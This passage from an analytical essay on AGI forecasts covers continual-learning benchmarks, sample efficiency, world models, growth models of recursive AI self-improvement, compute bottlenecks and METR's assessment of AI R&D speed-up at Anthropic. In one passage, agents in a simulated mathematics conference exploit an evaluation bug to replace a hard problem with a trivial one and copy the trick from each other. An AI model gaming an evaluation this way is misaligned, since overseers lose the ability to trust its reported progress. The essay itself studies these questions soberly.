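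*Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that better notes and better use of long contexts will make a rough substitute for continual learning quite useful during 2026 and 2027, without a breakthrough. It also says that notes can distract a model. Kimi K2.5, for example, kept bringing up a note unrelated to the conversation.

### How much agents gain from experience

To find out how well these substitutes work, researchers need to separate learning from ability, because a strong model can score well without learning anything. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, ran each system twice, once with its memory of earlier problems and once without. They then calculated

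gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has gained 15 of the 60 points it could have gained, or 25%. In one of the six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing table names, and scores higher if it needs fewer searches. Halfway through, the tables change, so some of what it has learned is no longer true.

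The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in context, gained 25.4%. The newer Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5% in the same set-up, though the margins of error overlap. Special memory software didn't clearly help. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with its full history in context, but only 8.6% with a program that kept a playbook of lessons, which cost more than three times as much. Systems often stuck with an early mistake even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. These results are evidence against relying on notes, and keeping everything in context won't work for a job that lasts years.

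*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with newer agents, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol. The agents worked through series of related machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. A quarter of the way through, agents that remembered earlier problems led those starting fresh by 24.0 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline the lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents still did better with memory.

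Experience saved the agents time but hardly improved their final solutions. That is partly a failure to learn, since the solutions didn't reliably improve even when agents were given relevant lessons from earlier problems. It also suggests that forgetting does less harm to a system that can work everything out again in half an hour. In a job that takes a person months to learn, forgetting would matter much more.

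*Learning on the Job* (2026) tested an agent built on Mistral Large on 97 tasks. The agent succeeded on 6.4% of attempts without memory, 10.3% with stored experience and 17.0% with instruction. However, it kept only 65% of the solutions it reached with instruction, compared with 88% of those it reached from experience. Its success rate rose to 28.9% when it read notes that a Claude Sonnet model had built up. Good notes can therefore help a lot, and stronger models may write better ones.

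The scores that look lowest need the most caution. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) consists of 120 professional assignments, each with five linked levels. Even with a second try after feedback, the best system, Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and finished 23.3% of the assignments. But to pass a level, an agent has to meet every requirement in it, and levels have about 27 requirements on average. An agent with an independent 98% chance of meeting each requirement would pass a level of that size only 58% of the time. Failing one level also forfeits the rest of the assignment. The test had no comparison run with memory wiped between assignments, so it can't show how much the agents learned from one to the next.

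All of these agents had fixed weights. Research on changing the weights during use is at an earlier stage. Google's Titans design adds a small memory module that updates its own weights when something surprising happens, while the main model stays frozen. Nested Learning, also from Google, gives a network some layers that change immediately and slower ones that stay stable. It was tested on models with at most 1.3 billion weights. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". He thinks human-level learning would require a system to gather its own training data and identify for itself what problem it faces, which nobody has demonstrated.

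Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. The tests from October and November don't show that this has happened, although companies may have unreleased methods that work better. Models do seem to lack continual learning, and this is probably the most serious of the five gaps for claim 1, because almost every job involves learning while doing it. This gap alone rules out AGI under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues.

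The lack of continual learning matters less to whether people would lose control of decisions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that LLMs would have a transformational impact even if they never learned continually, and an organization can hand decisions to a system that has to reread its notes each day. Continual learning could also make models harder to control. The computer scientist Yejin Choi points out that if a model keeps learning after release, the safety tests it passed beforehand may no longer be valid.

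### Learning from few examples

Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million by the age of 20. A model pretrained on ten trillion tokens gets roughly 7.5 trillion words, about 34,000 times as many. Amodei accepts that this gap is a puzzle but guesses that it doesn't matter.

In a November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever said that LLMs generalize inadequately and wondered why they do so well on benchmarks but disappoint in practical use. A learner that generalizes better needs less data because it draws a broader lesson from each example. More training adds examples without making the learner any better at using them. Sutskever therefore expected that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform what AI can do.

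Critics often use driving to illustrate how much more practice machines need than people. Transformer's writer had to log 50 supervised hours as a teenager to get a license in Florida, which is about 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's cars, which don't run on an LLM, have driven more than 200 million miles, over 130,000 times as far. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because many of those miles were ordinary trips by cars that could already drive, and the writer had already spent 16 years learning to see, move and predict what other people do.

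Amodei similarly notes that a brain starts with structure from evolution, whereas a language model starts with random weights. He places pretraining somewhere between evolution and a person's own learning, and learning in context between a person's long-term and short-term learning. On this view, a student's learning is fairly compared with how a pretrained model learns from its context, which takes far less data than pretraining.

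One weakness of the analogy between pretraining and evolution is that the genome is too small to store anything like the contents of a pretrained model. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, each worth two bits, which comes to less than one gigabyte, while a large model's weights take up several hundred gigabytes. Evolution must therefore mostly have passed on a good way of learning, along with biases such as a newborn's preference for face-like patterns. If so, a much more efficient learning method exists and is compact enough for someone to find.

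AGI may not need this method, because a company can pay for wasteful training once and copy the result a million times, while every person has to learn from the beginning. The waste matters only where there are too few examples, as in a new science or a company's choice of strategy, and the model has to learn from its context instead. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter suggests that it can learn quickly from context. The low gains that Asawa and colleagues measured suggest the opposite for longer, messier work, but they tested models from before GPT-6.

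### Models of cause and effect

When people carry umbrellas, the streets are often wet. A system that only observes could use umbrellas to predict wet streets, but it would need more than this correlation to predict that handing out umbrellas won't make the streets wet. A model that can predict the results of actions is a kind of world model. LeCun and others suspect that LLMs lack a good one because they learn about the world secondhand, from text, and that this is why they are unreliable on long tasks.

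LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). A video model that predicts every pixel spends much of its effort on details that nobody can predict, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. JEPA instead compresses what it sees into a shorter description and predicts the description of what comes next. In simplified form, training reduces

error = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

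where x is the present scene, a is an action, y is the scene that follows, E is the network that writes the descriptions and P is the network that predicts them. A robot can then try out actions in P and choose the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal. A version called V-JEPA 2 let a robot move objects it had never seen before. One danger is that E could give every scene the same description, which makes the error zero without teaching the system anything, so designers have to prevent this.

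LLM supporters reply that predicting text can produce a world model without anyone designing one. In 2022, researchers trained a small GPT-style model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. They found that the model's internal activity represented the state of the board, and that the model used this representation to play. But good predictions don't guarantee a good model of the world. Other researchers trained models that gave nearly flawless driving directions in New York City, but found that the models' internal maps contained nonsensical and physically impossible routes. A model with a wrong map may give good directions on familiar trips but fail when a street closes.

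Results on one task in the test by Asawa and colleagues support the critics more directly. Agents had to draw conclusions from medical studies containing misleading correlations of the kind epidemiologists have to rule out. Experts judged the task learnable, but no system learned much from experience, and the agents appeared to be misled by the correlations.

Still, an LLM trained with RL does a controlled experiment when it changes one line of a program and runs it again, and RL rewards it for predicting the outcome well enough to fix the program. This gives it practice with cause and effect in software, though not in the physical world. The lack of physical experience matters less to claim 1 than LeCun's emphasis suggests, because most definitions of AGI concern cognitive work. It matters even less to claim 4, since managers and officials make most of their decisions using documents and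 numbers.

World models are also hard to scale. The head of Odyssey, a startup that builds them, told the publication Transformer that current general-purpose ones are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". Better ones need first-person video of ordinary tasks, which is so scarce that startups pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry. An LLM could also use a good world model as a tool, so LeCun's approach could succeed without replacing LLMs.

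### Learning from experience instead of people

Pretraining is limited because it rewards a model only for predicting what people actually wrote. A model that perfectly predicted an average chess player's moves would copy that player's blunders, and more pretraining would not reward it for playing better. David Silver wants to build a system's intelligence through reinforcement learning from the start, with no human data to imitate. His main precedent is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that beat the leading chess engine, Stockfish, without studying any human games.

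Learners of this kind don't have to wait for a final pass or fail. In the 1980s, Sutton and Andrew Barto described temporal-difference learning, in which a system estimates its chance of success and corrects the estimate as it goes:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (next estimate − old estimate)

This version is for tasks with a reward only at the end, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose a chess program estimates a 60% chance of winning, then 45% after its opponent replies. If α is 0.1, the program lowers its estimate for the earlier position to 58.5%, long before the game ends. GRPO has no such running estimate, so it has to wait for the final score.

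But chess suits this approach unusually well. A computer can easily play millions of games, the rules always determine who won, and a program that plays against itself always has an opponent of the right strength. A system that starts from nothing would have a much harder time learning to write software. If a program is 100 characters long and each could be any of 50, random typing would produce that program once in 50¹⁰⁰ tries, so the system would almost never get a reward. Pretraining on human data solves this problem by giving RL some successes to reinforce.

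Silver's criticism therefore applies mainly to pretraining alone, and companies have already moved partway toward his position. Claude's part in the Riemann proof shows that a model that starts from human data can produce mathematics new to people. His approach has the same difficulty as theirs with work that no program can score.

Starting from human data may also have an advantage. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, told Transformer that LLMs seem to absorb an approximation of human values from what people write. A system that learned only from its own experience wouldn't start with those values, so if Silver succeeds in building one, people could find it harder to stay in control.

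### Inventing new concepts

Cao compares an LLM to a very dense net. More data and more weights make the mesh finer, but "there are always some small holes in it". He believes people think with a network of concepts that keeps growing, which is how our ancestors came up with ideas like number and entropy. In his view, once training ends, an LLM can only recombine what its fixed weights already contain.

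The trouble with Cao's argument is that a model can express many new concepts by recombining existing words. A physicist can define entropy in words that existed before anyone had the concept, so a model with fixed weights can write the definition too. It can then use the new term for as long as the definition stays in its context. The limit is how likely the model is to find the definition and notice that it is useful. Cao may be right that some ideas are so improbable that no model would find them in practice, but RL or a longer search could raise the chance of finding them. The model would also lose the concept when the conversation ended, so part of Cao's objection is about continual learning.

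His company's example doesn't settle the matter. Unreasonable Labs says its system, which combines an LLM with symbolic reasoning, proposed a layered lattice like a butterfly's wing when an engineer asked for a sheet that was strong, flexible and light. Transformer's writer and her editor each gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.8 and got designs they thought looked similar. Scientists had already published papers on butterfly-wing lattices for decades.

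The mathematical results of 2026 are better evidence. Claude's √X chain in the Riemann proof is hard to reconcile with the view that LLMs never have new ideas. But people still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies for November's series of results, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026).

In a talk at MIT on December 3, 2026, Hassabis said that current systems still make mistakes on basic problems and can't propose an original hypothesis like Riemann's (Huxiu, *诺奖得主哈萨比斯最新访谈*, 2026). Häggström heard a similar objection from a colleague less than a week after news of the proof and calls it moving the goalposts (*On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, 2026).

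Häggström is right if the standard is an ordinary person, since hardly anyone has posed a question of that importance. The complaint is fairer from Hassabis, who proposed his Einstein Test before the proof appeared, and it is a reasonable requirement for claim 2. But the fact that no AI is known to have posed a great question is weak evidence so far. Mathematicians took decades of work to learn how much depended on Riemann's question, and AI has been able to do important mathematics for only a short time. If a model had posed such a question this year, people might not have recognized its importance yet.

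### Whether AI could find what it lacks

Even if one of these gaps is real, LLMs might help researchers close it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a big idea is missing, as Hassabis estimates, and that nothing else would prevent AGI. If researchers with AI help have a chance q of finding the idea in time, the overall chance of AGI is 50% + 50% × q. That gives 60% if q is 20%, and 90% if q is 80%.

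There are good reasons to think q isn't small. People used to object that LLMs think in a single pass and can't reason at length, but the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that researchers have since overcome this. AI companies are also looking for alternatives to the transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs. OpenAI recently hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to study new designs. Researchers can also test a proposed learning method by training a model with it and measuring how much the model forgets or how many examples it needs, which is the kind of testable work AI does best.

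The tests can mislead, though, because a method that prevents forgetting in a model with a billion weights may fail in one with a trillion, and testing it at full size is expensive. Researchers also have to choose which of many ideas deserve such a test, and the TASTE results suggest that models are poor at such choices. The agents that Qin and colleagues studied did real machine-learning research, but they were improving solutions to set problems rather than looking for a new kind of learning. Genewein and colleagues think a true paradigm shift is nearly impossible to predict, so any exact value for q would be a guess.

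The reply also works better for some gaps than for others. Forgetting and the need for too many examples are easy to measure, so AI could try thousands of remedies and keep whatever works. An LLM could run those experiments without being able to learn continually. But if Cao is right that LLMs can't have truly new ideas, they can't think of the idea they are missing. People would have to supply it, and AI could only help them test it sooner.

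## When AI that improves AI speeds up and when it stalls

Claim 3, that AI will improve faster than people can follow, usually rests on recursive self-improvement, a loop in which better AI does more of the research on AI, which produces still better AI. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. But if each improvement makes the next one much harder to find, the loop slows down even when machines do all the research.

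### The growth model

Let A be the quality of AI software, defined so that A doubles when a model of the same ability takes half as much computing power to train. Let L be the amount of research effort. The growth rate of A is then

g = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort helps. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast, but researchers duplicate one another's work, so λ is usually lower. The exponent β sets how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from this model, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth.

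Now suppose AI does all the research. If better software also takes half as much computing power to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A and the formula becomes

g = c × A^(λ−β)

with a different constant. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). Progress therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β, or in other words if r = λ/β exceeds 1. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration, because it continues without any more people or chips.

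An r above 1 need not mean a sudden leap. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the second takes 11.2 and the third 10.4. The first five doublings take 52 months instead of the 60 they would take at a constant rate, and the first ten take seven and a half years. In theory, infinitely many doublings would fit into 12 / (1 − 0.933) months, or about 15 years, but physical limits would stop the process long before then.

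With β = 0.75, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 11% longer than the last, so progress slows but never stops. The tenth doubling takes two and a half years.

These examples leave out the jump in effort when AI takes over the research. Suppose AI suddenly supplies 100 times as much research effort as the human staff did. With λ = 0.6, the growth rate rises by a factor of 100^0.6, or about 16. Even with r at 0.8, the first ten doublings, which add up to a thousandfold improvement, would then take 13 months instead of nearly 17 years. Progress would still slow eventually, but a lot would have changed first. An acceleration can sustain itself only if r exceeds 1, but a burst of very fast progress can happen either way.

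### Estimates of r

If software quality and research effort have both grown at steady rates, r equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort, because g stays constant only if the growth in L^λ cancels the growth in A^β.

Computer chips are a useful test because people often cite them as proof that research slows down. Genewein and colleagues mention an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Over the same period, the computing power a dollar buys grew about 1.5-fold a year. If the 18-fold increase took about 45 years, the number of researchers grew less than 7% a year, and r is about 6. Ideas got harder to find, but not nearly fast enough to push r below 1. The true figure is lower, because this calculation credits all the progress to researchers, when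 chipmakers also needed increasingly expensive equipment.

For AI software, r seems to be much closer to 1. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their estimates ranged from below 1 to above it, with much of the probability above 1. They think a software explosion is hard to rule out, but that research inputs and outputs are measured so poorly that only experiments will settle the question.

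Cunningham and colleagues get an r of exactly 1 because they assume software efficiency and research inputs both tripled every year. Other estimates of software progress they cite range from 1.5-fold a year for small-scale pretraining to tenfold for the whole process of building a model. If inputs still tripled, r would be about 0.4 at the low estimate and 2.1 at the high one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that diminishing returns would not prevent an explosion, but warns that this finding relies on limited data and stylized assumptions.

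Some inputs to these models are guesses rather than measurements. A commenter on Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) complained that half the inputs to one of its estimates came from asking five lab employees to guess. Crude guesses are better than no evidence, but a model built on them is too imprecise to distinguish an r of 0.8, at which progress fades, from an r of 1.2, at which it accelerates.

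### Before AI does all the research

The basic model assumes full automation, but today's AI does only part of the work. To model partial automation, Cunningham and colleagues multiply r by the gain in research productivity from a more capable model and by the gain in capability from better software. The acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Going by past trends, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, those 4.5 points have to double the research effort, or increase it by roughly 15% per point.

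Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that the actual gain in productivity has been about 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, after a rise of 16 points since early 2025, and the sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09. At that rate, doubling the software raises research effort by slightly less than half, which is too little for the loop to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues also think the engineers' figure is very likely too high.

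This conclusion depends heavily on the estimates used. If software improves tenfold a year and r is 2.1, the threshold drops to about 7% per point, and a gain of 9% would already exceed it. If the engineers were only twice as productive, the gain would be about 4% and the loop would fall short on either estimate of r. AI research has probably not yet reached a self-sustaining acceleration, but these numbers are not enough to establish that.

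A second method suggests the threshold is further away. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes to running AI by an exponent that measures how well a better model substitutes for more copies of a worse one. Estimates from 2023 put this exponent between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, a lab would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI to reach 15%. Labs don't publish this spending share, and the exponent combines two studies of different tasks and older models, so the method is mostly useful for showing what labs could disclose.

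Both methods describe the present, and the gain per point is probably rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* finds that productivity gains had not reached the threshold but that newer systems were likely approaching it. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the economists who developed the model, write in METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) that the link from capability to research speed is the most uncertain, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

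### Whether thinking can replace experiments

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas, mostly by training models. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats the need for chips as one of the strongest objections to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. If two labs each have enough chips for ten large experiments a week, the one with a million AI researchers might learn little more than the one with a thousand.

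How serious this is depends on how well careful thought can stand in for experiments. Economists describe it with the elasticity of substitution, σ, in a formula such as

effort = (½ K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is the computing power available for experiments and L is research labor. The equal weights of ½ are only for illustration. When σ is exactly 1, the formula turns into √(K × L). The table holds K at 1 and adds labor.

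| Research labor | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |

If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling. In the first column, adding any number of AI researchers can at most double research effort.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how this changes the condition for an explosion. With σ above 1, compute isn't a bottleneck and r only has to exceed 1, as before. With σ equal to 1, λ is multiplied by labor's share of research effort, so if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, that share has to exceed 83%. With σ below 1, an explosion requires β to be negative, meaning every improvement makes the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion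 without AI.

They then estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got two incompatible answers. In their main version, which counts raw computing power, the estimate was 2.58. As chips became cheaper relative to staff, the companies bought far more computing power per employee, which suggests that compute easily replaces labor.

The other version counts experiments close in size to the largest models. If computing power becomes ten times cheaper while the largest models need a thousand times more of it, an experiment at that scale costs 100 times as much. The price of such experiments rose faster than wages, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on them, as one would expect if researchers can't do without them. The estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable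 from zero, which would mean no substitution at all.

So the same spending data support an explosion or rule one out, depending on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. The data can't show which is right, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, that research used a third as much compute as training at every company in every year. That implies the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, which makes the second estimate especially doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for OpenAI in 2024, that experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs. This ratio is 27 times the one Whitfill and Wu assumed, although part of the gap may come from what each source counts as an experiment.

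Small experiments offer a way around the problem. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests. That raises the limit once, but to remove it, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting from small tests or at choosing which tests to run.

The ceiling may also be higher than the table shows, because the table starts from an even balance of labor and compute. If σ is again 0.5 but a lab has 100 units of compute for each unit of labor, labor is scarce, and adding more of it could raise research effort about a hundredfold. Compute at the labs has grown faster than staff for years, so they may have some of this extra room to gain from more labor.

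Research on algorithms that help only in large training runs could also be wasted on a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute. If T stays at 1,000, improving the software from 1 to 1,000 raises capability from 1,000 to a million, and further improvement adds nothing. There is evidence that past progress leaned this way. But researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because their budgets kept growing and they had no reason to look for others. A lab with a fixed stock of chips would have such a reason, as university labs do today.

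### Training runs, taste and factories

Long training runs can limit the loop even when chips are plentiful. If training a new model takes three months, the AI researchers can get a better model at most four times a year. This hardly matters in the example with r at 1.2, because each doubling takes longer than three months until the software has improved a millionfold. But in the burst after a hundredfold jump in effort, the first doubling takes about three weeks, so waiting for training would slow progress a lot. Developers could shorten the runs and accept a smaller gain from each one, and some improvements, such as faster code for running a model, need no retraining.

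Work that depends on research taste is harder to speed up. Models did poorly on the TASTE test of judging research proposals, and if people still have to choose the directions, their speed limits how fast the research can go. Suppose the stages of research happen one after another, and people do 20% of the work and never get faster. Even if AI did the other 80% instantly, the whole process would be only five times as fast.

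*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this limit. It divides research into many complementary tasks, some of which only people can do. Greater efficiency provides more AI labor per chip, while greater capability shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. In the paper's simple example, efficiency gains alone can speed up research no more than fivefold, but AI capable enough to halve the human share raises the limit to tenfold. The loop can therefore stall even while AI keeps getting more efficient, if it doesn't also become able to do the remaining human work.

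Some evidence suggests that current agents run out of ideas quickly. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimizes an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples by taking the low-hanging fruit. METR tested agents on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found savings cheaply at first, but their progress roughly leveled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human work cost an estimated $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, and its returns fell much more slowly. The agents' curve comes from a single run, so it is better evidence that returns diminish than of where they stop.

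Even if AI is very good at one part of the work, the other parts can limit overall progress. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI improves only one. Even if that process came to need no computing power, overall efficiency would only double, and then the gains would end. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI will probably be best at the improvements that are easiest to check. They think it should help more with running models efficiently than with inventing new network designs.

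The acceleration might also be limited to AI research, since the loop needs only the skills that improve AI. Claim 3 would then be true in a narrow sense while claim 2 remained false. This might not last, because a system good only at optimization might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would improve AI at everything else.

Hardware is the slowest part to change, but AI can improve it too. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, improves chip technology, or increases chip production. The last two can add compute, which the software loop can't, but they depend on factories and equipment. Genewein and colleagues point out that nobody can speed up physical manufacturing arbitrarily.

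Money connects these loops, because a company with better AI earns more and can buy more chips. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, the strengths of the loops add up. Their estimate of a 9% gain per point gives the software loop a strength of about 0.56, so loops that run through revenue would need to supply another 0.44 for the total to reach 1. That may be possible, but they haven't estimated how strong the revenue loops are, and they expect these loops to work more slowly. Local opposition can slow them further. It stopped at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

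### Google DeepMind's four routes to superintelligence

Self-improvement is one of four routes that Genewein and colleagues describe from AGI to superintelligence. The second is scaling, which means larger models, more data, and more copies running faster. The third is a paradigm shift, such as a new kind of network or learning method. The fourth is groups of AI agents that coordinate, as people do in companies and markets, to solve problems that none could solve alone. These routes can run in parallel and help one another. For example, if self-improvement stalls for lack of chips, a new learning method that needs fewer of them could restart it.

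Genewein and colleagues also use "self-improvement" more broadly than the growth model does. AI can improve the code and chip designs behind its successors, which they compare to genetic evolution. It can produce data (such as AlphaZero's games against itself), proofs and tools that later systems reuse, which resembles human culture. Agents can also specialize and put the resources they save into more specialists. Today most gains from using many agents come from working in parallel rather than specializing, and it is unclear whether that will change.

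They list seven things that could slow or stop progress, along with what might offset each of them.

| Friction | How it could slow progress | What could offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Good human-made data grows too slowly for larger models | Simulations, RL practice, and model output improved by longer reasoning |
| Resources | Investment, chips and energy can't keep growing fast enough | Revenue from AI, more efficient methods, new infrastructure |
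| Limits of the paradigm | Large pretrained networks with additions can't reach AGI | New components or new methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
| Harder research | Easy discoveries run out and experiments get bigger | More AI researchers and better choice of experiments |
| Abstraction barrier | Models reuse human concepts but can't form new ones from raw data | Learning through interaction, or many systems working together |
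| Evaluation | Nobody can quickly and reliably score general ability above the human level | AI-made tests, or open-ended goals such as scientific progress |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, public backlash or regulation hold development back | Economic and military competition |

They think that research getting harder may slow progress only slightly once AI can do the work. Training 18 times as many human researchers takes years, while a company might start 18 times as many copies of an AI researcher within hours by moving chips from other jobs. This is a good argument about the thinking part of research, but the copies would still compete for the same experimental compute, and the chips moved to run them would no longer be available for testing their ideas.

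Evaluation may be the more serious obstacle to self-improvement, because the process depends on identifying which changes are improvements. Savings in compute are easy to measure, but better general judgment is hard to verify, especially when the system's judgment exceeds that of the people checking it. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which one agent found a bug that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Other agents copied the trick, though some tried to alert the organizers. With a similar flaw in its evaluation, a self-improvement loop would appear to progress rapidly without making any real progress. This is another reason to expect AI to improve faster first on tasks that a program can score.

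### Thorstad's objections and the replies

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that people who predict a sustained intelligence explosion assume far more growth than they have evidence for. Diminishing returns are one of his five reasons for doubt. He doesn't claim that they make an explosion impossible, since a strong enough growth assumption can always overcome them, but he wants evidence for such an assumption.

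Among others, Thorstad criticizes Nick Bostrom, who calls the difficulty of making a system more intelligent its "recalcitrance". According to a *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, Bostrom assumes that this difficulty falls rapidly, on the grounds that hardware and software advances have doubled intelligence every 18 months. In the growth model, a steady doubling under constant human effort means β is zero. If λ is 1 and AI then takes over the research, each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first doubling took 18 months, infinitely many more would follow within the next 18 months.

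Thorstad replies that intelligence hasn't been doubling. Hardware has improved exponentially for fifty years, but each improvement has added less to what machines can do, so recalcitrance seems to have risen. He is right to reject Bostrom's assumption. Research effort has not been constant either, and estimates of r near 1 imply a β well above zero.

His evidence depends on how one measures intelligence, so it counts less against the model with r. A test score may rise by equal steps for each tenfold increase in compute, while the length of task that AI can finish doubles every few months. The loop depends directly on how much research the better system can do, not on either measure. In the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, capability rises by only 4.5 points with each doubling of software quality, which looks like diminishing returns, but the loop would still sustain itself if those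 points doubled research effort.

Another reply, *Rebooting the singularity*, separates a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one that gives up the most ambitious growth claims. It argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. It also offers evidence from machine learning and a new mathematical model in support of strong growth. The argument for the weak version is more convincing, given how uncertain the estimates of r are.

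Genewein and colleagues accept that frictions normally turn explosive growth into an S-curve long before it becomes infinite, and that nobody knows where growth in AI research would level off. For people trying to keep up, that point matters more than the fact that growth eventually slows. In the earlier example with r at 0.8, each doubling takes longer than the last, as Thorstad would expect, yet the software still improves a thousandfold in 13 months. That result requires a hundredfold jump in research effort and enough chips to test the ideas, and the supply of chips is the more doubtful of the two.

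## How much AI is speeding up AI research now

The speed of such a loop depends on how much AI already helps the people who build it. Until recently, outsiders had to rely on what AI companies chose to publish about this. In August 2026, Anthropic opened its internal records to METR, the nonprofit that produced the time-horizon figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is now the best public evidence on claim 3, that AI will improve faster than people can follow. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. If AI caused that change, it is already speeding up its own development, though the loop may or may not be able to sustain itself.

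### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR assigned the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff to the assessment from August 12 to October 29. They studied benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and that Anthropic could decline individual requests.

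The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the multi-benchmark Epoch Capabilities Index. METR could date each model by when most Anthropic employees got access to it, and could therefore include models the company never released. Since October 2025, AECI has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The choice of method affects the estimate more. An index of this kind converts test scores into ability, and the conversion depends on how hard the remaining tasks are. A rise from 90% to 95% on a benchmark is a small gain in ability if the last tasks are barely harder than the rest, and a large one if they are much harder. Under different assumptions of this sort, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. When METR included models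 from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow. For example, an increase in AECI growth from 15 points a year to 29 would give the ratio of 1.9. But if Anthropic's normal pace was 18 points a year, the speed-up relative to that pace would be only 1.6.

METR therefore didn't base its judgment on AECI alone, and said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement), notes that the METR team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. These low expectations make it less likely that the result came from wishful reading of the data.

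### A jump or a faster trend

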